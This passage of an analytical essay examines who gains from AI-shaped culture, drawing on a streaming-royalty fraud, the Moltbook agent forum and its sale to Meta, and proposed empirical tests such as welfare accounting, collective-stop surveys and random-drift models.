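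Streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, so most of Smith's money came from other musicians. If a service divides $1 million among 200 million plays, a singer with one million plays receives $5,000. If bots add ten million plays, their operator receives about $47,600 and the singer's share falls to about $4,760, although just as many people listened to her. The operator's subscriptions add a little to the pool, but less than he takes out. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, Smith's lawyers argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. Spread over a million artists, $8 million is only $8 each, but together they lost as much as Smith took.

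In October 2026 a judge sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison and ordered him to give up $8,091,843.64, roughly what prosecutors say he made. He had use of the money for years, but after prison he may well be worse off than if he had never begun. Others probably gained, including the people in several countries whom Smith enlisted to open accounts, and the head of the AI music company, who was presumably paid for supplying hundreds of thousands of songs. The streaming services collected subscription fees from the bots' accounts. Deezer can now sell its detection software to the rest of the industry, and it gains from publicity about how serious the problem is.

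The fraud supports the view that culture serves the people who own the systems, though here the owner was stealing from the platforms rather than running one. It also shows that an audience can be entirely artificial while the money still comes from human listeners, since the bots could earn nothing without their subscriptions.

Some people listen to AI-made songs, often without knowing it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Yet nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one such song. The two figures don't prove that most users are mistaken, because they describe different groups and a single song in a library of thousands was enough to count.

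According to The Decoder, 97% of people in an earlier survey couldn't tell AI-made songs from human-made ones in a blind test. Listeners who can't hear the difference may enjoy an AI-made song just as much, but they may care about more than the sound. In Wendel's survey, 72% of users wanted to know when their service recommends fully AI-made music, and 41% wanted to filter it out. For the first group, a label would be enough to let them choose some of these songs knowingly instead of being mildly deceived.

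### Moltbook, a forum without human members

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was supposed to have only AI agents as members. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from its first eight months. The forum resembled Reddit in many ways. A few posts drew enormous discussion while most drew almost none, and interest in a post faded at about the same rate as on human platforms.

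On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, such as downvotes on long discussions, but they don't know what causes the difference.

It is hard to say how much of this the agents wrote on their own. The forum claimed more than 1.5 million agents, but only about 185,000 posted or commented, and the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled all 1.5 million. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent. Language models probably composed most of the text, but people wrote the agents' instructions and could tell them what to post.

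Much of the writing was also repetitive. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that in the first three and a half days, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of a few templates and 93.5% of comments got no reply. Li found that four accounts, posting within a second of each other, produced 32% of all comments over two weeks. After the forum's managers intervened, the four accounts' share fell to 0.5%. Some of the most alarming screenshots, which made headlines around the world, came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

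The people who profited are easier to find. In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook and hired its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. The companies didn't disclose the price, according to Fortune (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) advised Octane AI, a company funded by several Silicon Valley investors, on the sale, so those investors may have gained too. Meta wanted the forum partly for its register of agents. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a post in which a Meta executive described the registered agents as "verified and tethered to human owners". Meta evidently values the agents because they serve people who might become its customers.

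Speculators also made and lost money. Someone launched a cryptocurrency called MOLT alongside the forum, with no official link to it. Its market value reached $93 million before the price fell by 75%, according to DL News' *What is Moltbook?*. BeInCrypto puts the peak at over $120 million and the value in late February at under $2 million, before Meta's purchase pushed it up again. People who sold early gained at the expense of people who bought late, and this could happen whether or not the agents had interesting ideas, as long as people thought they might.

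Moltbook therefore supports the view that AI-shaped culture serves owners, at least in the site's first months. For a few weeks it also entertained the many people who read screenshots of it. It gives little support to the view that this culture serves AI systems, because copies and upvotes aren't welfare, and people supplied the machines, the money and many of the ideas.

The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000, then fell by more than 90%, and hardly any new ones arrived. Yet in October 2026 the remaining agents were still publishing about 10,000 posts a day, long after most of the public had lost interest. Some of their owners may have forgotten about them. A forgotten agent is like the dead man's horoscope program, since it posts for other agents until somebody stops paying. The company that sells it computing time gains a little, and perhaps nobody else does.

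### The nearest thing to a culture without a beneficiary

Somebody has probably gained on balance in every case so far, so neither the strongest nor the middle version of the claim that culture serves no human is true of any of them. In nearly every case, the owners of a platform, a model or a set of accounts are among those who gained. The weak version might be true of Twitter's angry political posts, and perhaps of platforms that spend heavily to win viewers from each other, but nobody has shown that a better arrangement would leave the platforms' owners no worse off.

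An individual AI-made work can benefit nobody. Suppose that a retired teacher pays $10 for a month of a song-making service, generates 500 songs and uploads them all. She finds it tedious, nobody ever plays the songs, and she earns nothing. The service gains $10, minus its costs, but it would have earned the same $10 if she had generated one song and given up. So at least 499 of the songs benefit nobody.

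AI makes millions of songs a month, so there may already be many like these. They are harmless compared with a belief that ruins its believers, and they don't spread. They last only because storage is cheap and nobody has a reason to delete them. That is changing at Deezer, which Belfiore reports plans to remove songs linked to fraud and songs that nobody has played for several months.

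## What observations would tell the claims apart

Meta's profits fit the view that AI-shaped culture serves owners. They would also fit the early years of a drift that later harms owners too. To choose between the claims, researchers need observations about which the claims disagree:

| Observation | Culture serves the public | Culture serves owners or rulers | Culture helps institutions or AI systems persist | Culture serves nobody |
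|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Audiences | Owners or rulers, whatever happens to audiences | Budgets, users or copies grow, but people needn't gain | No group of people, on net |
| Owners change course | The change lasts only if audiences like it | The culture follows and stays changed | It returns to whatever keeps the institution or system going | It doesn't follow, or soon returns |
| Everyone could stop together | Users would want payment | Owners would want payment | Managers might want payment, but few others would | People would stop for nothing, or pay for a stop |
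| What spreads more than luck explains | Content that is good for audiences | Content that is good for owners | Content that brings in money, users or computing power | Content that is merely good at spreading |
| Payment ends | Volunteers may keep it going | It shrinks | It lasts while the institution or system can pay | It may last if copying costs almost nothing |

A good film can please its audience and make money for its studio, so the first two answers can both be true, and one row will seldom be enough to decide a case.

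### Gains and losses by party

The most direct test is to work out who gains and who loses. For an AI-made video feed, researchers would list the platform's shareholders and staff, its suppliers, the advertisers, the people who make clips, the viewers and the people who don't watch. They would then estimate how much better or worse off the feed leaves each group, compared with a single alternative such as the same platform without the feed. If viewers lose and shareholders gain, the feed serves its owners. If every group loses on average, the feed may serve nobody, but researchers would still have to check whether some people within each group gain.

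Researchers usually have to estimate what would have happened without an AI feed by looking somewhere else. If a platform launches its feed in Portugal six months before Spain, they can roughly compare the two countries during those months. But if Spanish viewers already have a rival's feed, the comparison shows only the effect of adding one more.

A count of gains and harms can also easily leave people out, such as the non-users who Bursztyn and colleagues found were harmed. It can easily overcount advertisers' gains too, because a shoe shop's extra sales may have been taken from another shop.

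### Whether culture follows its owners

Suppose a platform's owner decides to halve the share of AI-made clips in its feed. Researchers could measure that share before the change, a month later and two years later. Ideally, the owner would make the change only in randomly chosen cities, so that the other cities would show what would have happened without it.

If the share of AI clips halves and stays there, the owner is in control, as one would expect from most of Adorno and Horkheimer's account. If it gradually rises again while the owner still wants it low, that supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim. But the reason for the rise matters. The owner may have given in because viewers were leaving for a rival, which would be a collective action problem that a common rule could end. Makers may have learned to disguise AI clips as human ones. Or the AI system that ranks the clips may have kept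 finding new ways to promote whatever holds attention, which comes closest to a culture that nobody controls.

An owner's ability to change a chatbot's answers quickly is weak evidence of control over culture. xAI shifted Grok's political answers within days, but that shift might not last, and it doesn't show that users' beliefs changed. Owners also seldom try to change what is making them money, so the absence of failed attempts is very weak evidence of control.

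This test can show who is in charge, but finding out whether they benefit from being in charge requires an account of their gains and losses.

### Offers to pay for a collective stop

In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), researchers gave people a chance of earning up to $200 for deactivating Instagram for a month. Such an offer measures only what each person gains from Instagram while everyone else stays on it.

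Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students about leaving social media together. If a product's users would pay for everyone to stop using it, the product seems to benefit nobody, but its owners might still gain, so researchers should ask the owners the same question.

The following figures are invented. Gamma and Delta, the two platforms from the earlier example, each earn $6 million a year when both flood their feeds with AI-made videos and $10 million when both limit them. Researchers ask each party what it would want, or pay, for a one-year stop:

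| Party | If only this party stops | If everyone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma's owner | Wants $2 million | Would pay $4 million |
| Delta's owner | Wants $2 million | Would pay $4 million |
| The chip supplier's owners | Want $2 million | Want $2 million |
| 700,000 viewers who dislike the flood | Want $1.4 million | Would pay $2.1 million |
| 300,000 viewers who like it | Want $1.5 million | Want $0.9 million |
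| People who make the AI clips | Want $1 million | Want $1 million |

The last column shows that both platforms' owners and most viewers would rather be rid of the flood. The supplier's owners, the makers and 300,000 viewers do benefit from it. So the flood serves some people, but not those who run it. The middle column alone would suggest that everybody benefits, because everybody would want to be paid to stop while others carried on.

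The parties who want a joint stop would together pay $10.1 million for it, and the others would accept $3.9 million to join. A deal is therefore possible, but the parties who would have to be paid to stop are beneficiaries.

Getting honest answers from owners would be hard. No researcher can afford to pay Meta to close a feed, and a company that expects regulators to read its answer will choose it carefully. Researchers could instead ask owners to sign a pledge that takes effect only if every rival signs too. An owner who would prefer that all the companies stop together risks little by signing, because nothing happens if a rival refuses. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since the owner's lawyers may worry that competition authorities would treat the pledge as a cartel.

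If AI-made feeds are expensive to run and viewers love them, the owners could gain by agreeing to stop running them, even though viewers would lose. Owners' willingness to stop is therefore evidence only about whether the feeds benefit owners.

The survey question also has to name the right alternative. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models people who post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. Each gains approval by doing so, but when others who think alike do the same, their real opinion disappears from the site, and they all see more posts they disagree with. On intense topics, they can end up worse off than if everyone had posted honestly. They might want payment before agreeing to close the site, yet be willing to pay for a more honest one, so a survey that asked only about closing it would not detect this loss.

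### What spreads, and whom it helps

The Price equation links changes in average welfare to the covariance between how far variants spread and how much they benefit people. To estimate that covariance for audiences, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to see each clip in a sample or to a control group that doesn't see it, then ask both groups the next day how they felt about their evening. For owners, researchers could add up each clip's advertising income and subtract the income it took from rival platforms. They would then check whether the clips that spread furthest did more or less good than the rest.

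As in the earlier table of signs, if audiences gain, the result favours the claim that the public benefits. If audiences lose, the result favours Adorno and Horkheimer's claim when owners gain, and the drift claim when owners lose too.

A random sample of clips could give the wrong answer, because a few clips get most of the views. If ten clips out of a million account for half of all viewing, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. Researchers would do better to sample clips in proportion to their views. Some harms also build up over many clips. One video before bed may be harmless even if two hours of videos every night are not, so researchers should also give some volunteers a different feed for several months.

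Volunteers can't watch millions of clips, so researchers will be tempted to have a language model rate them. Guilbeault and colleagues warn that the tools people use to describe culture now also act within it. They compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and expect that as these tools get better at describing where a culture is, they will get worse at forecasting where it is going. A model that favors the same features as the model that made a clip may also overrate the clip, and researchers would notice only if they compared its ratings with people's.

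### What happens when payment ends

Platforms end bonus schemes, sponsors withdraw and apps close, so researchers often don't need an experiment to see whether a culture outlasts its support. They need to record how much of the culture is left after a month and after a year, and who is keeping it going.

If fans go on writing stories about a cancelled series, they presumably get something from it. If the makers of AI images leave Facebook when it stops paying them, they were probably there for the money. Their leaving wouldn't show that the audience got nothing from the images, since listeners may badly miss an orchestra that closes when it loses its grant.

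The test is more useful for culture that AI systems exchange with each other. The companies that host Moltbook's remaining agents could find out which ones their owners have forgotten by emailing each owner to ask whether to keep the agent running. An owner who says yes probably benefits from it.

An agent that earned its own hosting fee would be a more serious case, since it would not stop when someone's payment ran out. A few such agents whose posts no person read or profited from would be better evidence for the extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe than millions of forgotten agents.

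### Comparison with random copying

The tests so far assume that some variants win for a reason. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) showed that a few variants can become enormously popular without one, while most stay rare. Their model is random drift, as in the village with two equally easy lullabies, except that people occasionally invent something new.

The result is close to a power law, in which the proportion of variants with popularity *v* is

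P(*v*) = C/*v*^α

where C and α are constants. If α is 2, for example, variants that are ten times as popular are a hundred times as rare. Bentley and colleagues found that first names in the 1990 American census fitted this pattern, with an α of 1.73 for men and 1.93 for women. The model also predicts that α rises with the rate at which new variants appear. The census sample had 4,275 female names and only 1,219 male ones, from which they predicted a gap of 0.13 between women and men. The gap in lists of baby names was 0.14. Decorations on prehistoric German pottery also fitted well, but citations of patents fitted less well, perhaps because patent rules require people to cite relevant inventions.

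To use this as a test, researchers would compare the popularity of AI-made songs, for example, with what random copying would produce. If the two match, random copying is enough to explain which songs became popular, without supposing that they served anyone. If they differ, something may be favouring certain songs. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that random copying explained the popularity of American dog breeds over 50 years, except for large swings in certain breeds, which are therefore the breeds to investigate.

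Very different processes can leave the same pattern. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) concluded that almost nothing about the rise and fall of baby names is random, although the overall statistics look like pure random drift.

The German pots have been even harder to interpret. One analysis found random copying, and another found that potters preferred rare designs. Kandler and Shennan (2013) then rejected random copying as an adequate explanation. Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016), in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, studied 5,804 of the vessels. They found that none of their models fitted if the potters' habits had stayed the same throughout, and suggested that the habits changed over time. Since experts disagree this much about pots from one valley, a single graph of song popularity won't settle much.

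Tracking each variant's share over time helps show whether people are copying at random. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* counts the power law among the "less diagnostic predictions" of random copying and gives a better one. If *N* people copy at random, the change in a variant's share from one round to the next should have a variance of *v*(1 − *v*)/*N*, where *v* is its current share. With 10,000 listeners, a song with 1% of plays should typically gain or lose about 0.1 percentage points per round. Random copying is therefore a poor explanation for a jump to 2% in one round.

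Another clue is that names and dog breeds that become popular quickly also tend to lose popularity quickly, which random copying doesn't predict (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017, *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*).

*N* is hard to determine on a platform. If a ranking program shows one song to a million people at once, they haven't made a million independent choices, and a large jump may be one chance event that the program amplified.

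Even a perfect match with random copying wouldn't show that a culture is harmless. Bentley and colleagues point out that variants can be equal to each other without being equal to every variant that people might have had. For example, a platform might remove every clip that lets people sleep, leaving a thousand that are equally good at keeping them awake. Which of those became popular would then look random. Data that rule out random copying would show some kind of selection or bias, but not whom it serves.

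### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much widely consumed content comes from people, how common and how deep relationships with AI systems are, and how culture passes from person to person as AI spreads. They also want tests of whether AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or create new ideologies. They admit that many systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment.

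Sahoo turns similar ideas into a single score, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It has four parts:

| Part | What it measures | When it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to works not made by AI | Nobody spends time on AI-made works |
| Selection | Share of curation decisions under meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | People oversee every channel's choices |
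| Participation | Time people spend with each other, as a share of all their social time with people or AI | Nobody socialises with AI |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture compared with human-made culture | AI-made culture is at least as varied |

The index is a weighted average of these four numbers, and citizens' assemblies would choose the weights.

None of the four parts measures whether anyone is better off. A dictatorship would score 1 for production, selection and participation if officials wrote every song, censors chose every broadcast and people talked only to other people. It would also score 1 for diversity if it allowed a few AI-made songs that were as varied as the officials' own.

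The participation score can fall when someone's life improves. A widow who talks to a neighbour for ten minutes a day and never uses AI scores 1. If an AI companion persuades her to join a choir, and she then spends two hours a day with people and one hour with the companion, her score drops to 0.67.

Sahoo proposes that regulators investigate whenever one part falls by more than a set amount within a year, and argues that harm could then not spread undetected for more than a year. But if the limit were five percentage points, a score that fell by four points a year would lose 40 points in a decade without triggering a review, unless the assembly had also set a minimum level.

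Kulveit and colleagues think that human participation kept culture tolerably good for people. Researchers could test this by measuring participation and benefit separately in music, news and companionship, across several countries, as AI's share of each grows. If audiences gain less from what spreads as AI's share rises, and owners find it harder to change course, the claim becomes stronger. If neither happens even where AI does most of the work, it becomes weaker. A fall in participation can't by itself be proof of harm, because whether people need to participate in order to benefit is the question in dispute.

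### Hidden gains and hidden losses

Both sides can protect their claims from any evidence. Suppose a feed loses money for five years. Someone who thinks culture serves owners can reply that the feed keeps rivals out of the market. If rivals arrive anyway, he can say the feed distracts voters from taxing the rich, and if taxes rise, he can say it serves the owners' long-term interests.

The other side can also explain away contrary evidence. If viewers say they are happy, Sahoo can reply that they haven't noticed what they lost, and if the owners are rich, that their losses will come later.

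Some gains and losses are hidden. A newspaper can lose money every year and still win its owner favours from ministers. The British children who ate sweets coloured with lead didn't know what the lead was doing to them. But other evidence can reveal such effects. If the newspaper wins its owner favours, his building firm should win more public contracts while the paper supports the government, and fewer after he sells it. A blood test can detect lead even in a child who enjoys the sweets.

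Anyone who proposes a hidden gain or loss should say, before looking at the evidence, who would gain or lose, what trace this would leave, and by when. If we accept an owner's hidden benefit without a trace, we should accept a hidden loss on the same terms, and then no observation could decide between the two claims. A writer whose first two explanations have failed also deserves less trust when offering a third.

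The extreme outcome in the gradual disempowerment claim has no specified date and depends on AI taking over most human roles, so no finding from 2026 could rule it out. The intermediate steps are easier to test because they should appear first where AI has already taken over the most roles.

Each answer could fail in a way that its supporters could agree on in advance:

- **Culture serves the public.** Viewers who give up a feed together for a year say they are better off, sleep more and see more of their friends, and most don't return when they can.
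- **Culture serves owners.** The owners of rival platforms sign a binding pledge to stop, and the following year all of them, including their suppliers' shareholders, are better off than comparable owners elsewhere.
- **Culture helps institutions or AI systems persist.** Content that brings them money, users or computing power spreads no further than other content, and what they produce dwindles once people stop wanting it.
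- **Culture serves nobody.** One group of people turns out to be better off on balance, compared with the same alternative that researchers used for everyone else.

The last of these observations is the easiest to find, but it does not refute the weakest version of the claim. Evidence against the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues would require a longer record showing that, as AI made and chose more and more of culture, audiences kept benefiting from what spread and owners' changes kept lasting.

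### What only platforms know

Outsiders can recruit volunteers, open test accounts and count public posts. They usually can't see what a platform showed people who scrolled past without clicking, what its ranking program promotes, which accounts it classifies as bots or how much each feature earns. They also usually can't see chatbot companies' records of private conversations, ratings and changes to a model's instructions.

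The most valuable records may be those of the companies' own experiments. Platforms often withhold a new feature from a small group of users for months to see what difference it makes, and researchers can use that group for comparison. But if one student in a hundred lacks the feed while her friends all have it, the experiment measures only the marginal benefit. To learn what would happen if everyone stopped using the feed, the company would have to withhold it from whole schools or towns.

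The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study risks to society. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and it could well argue that these include its ranking formula and its earnings from each feature.
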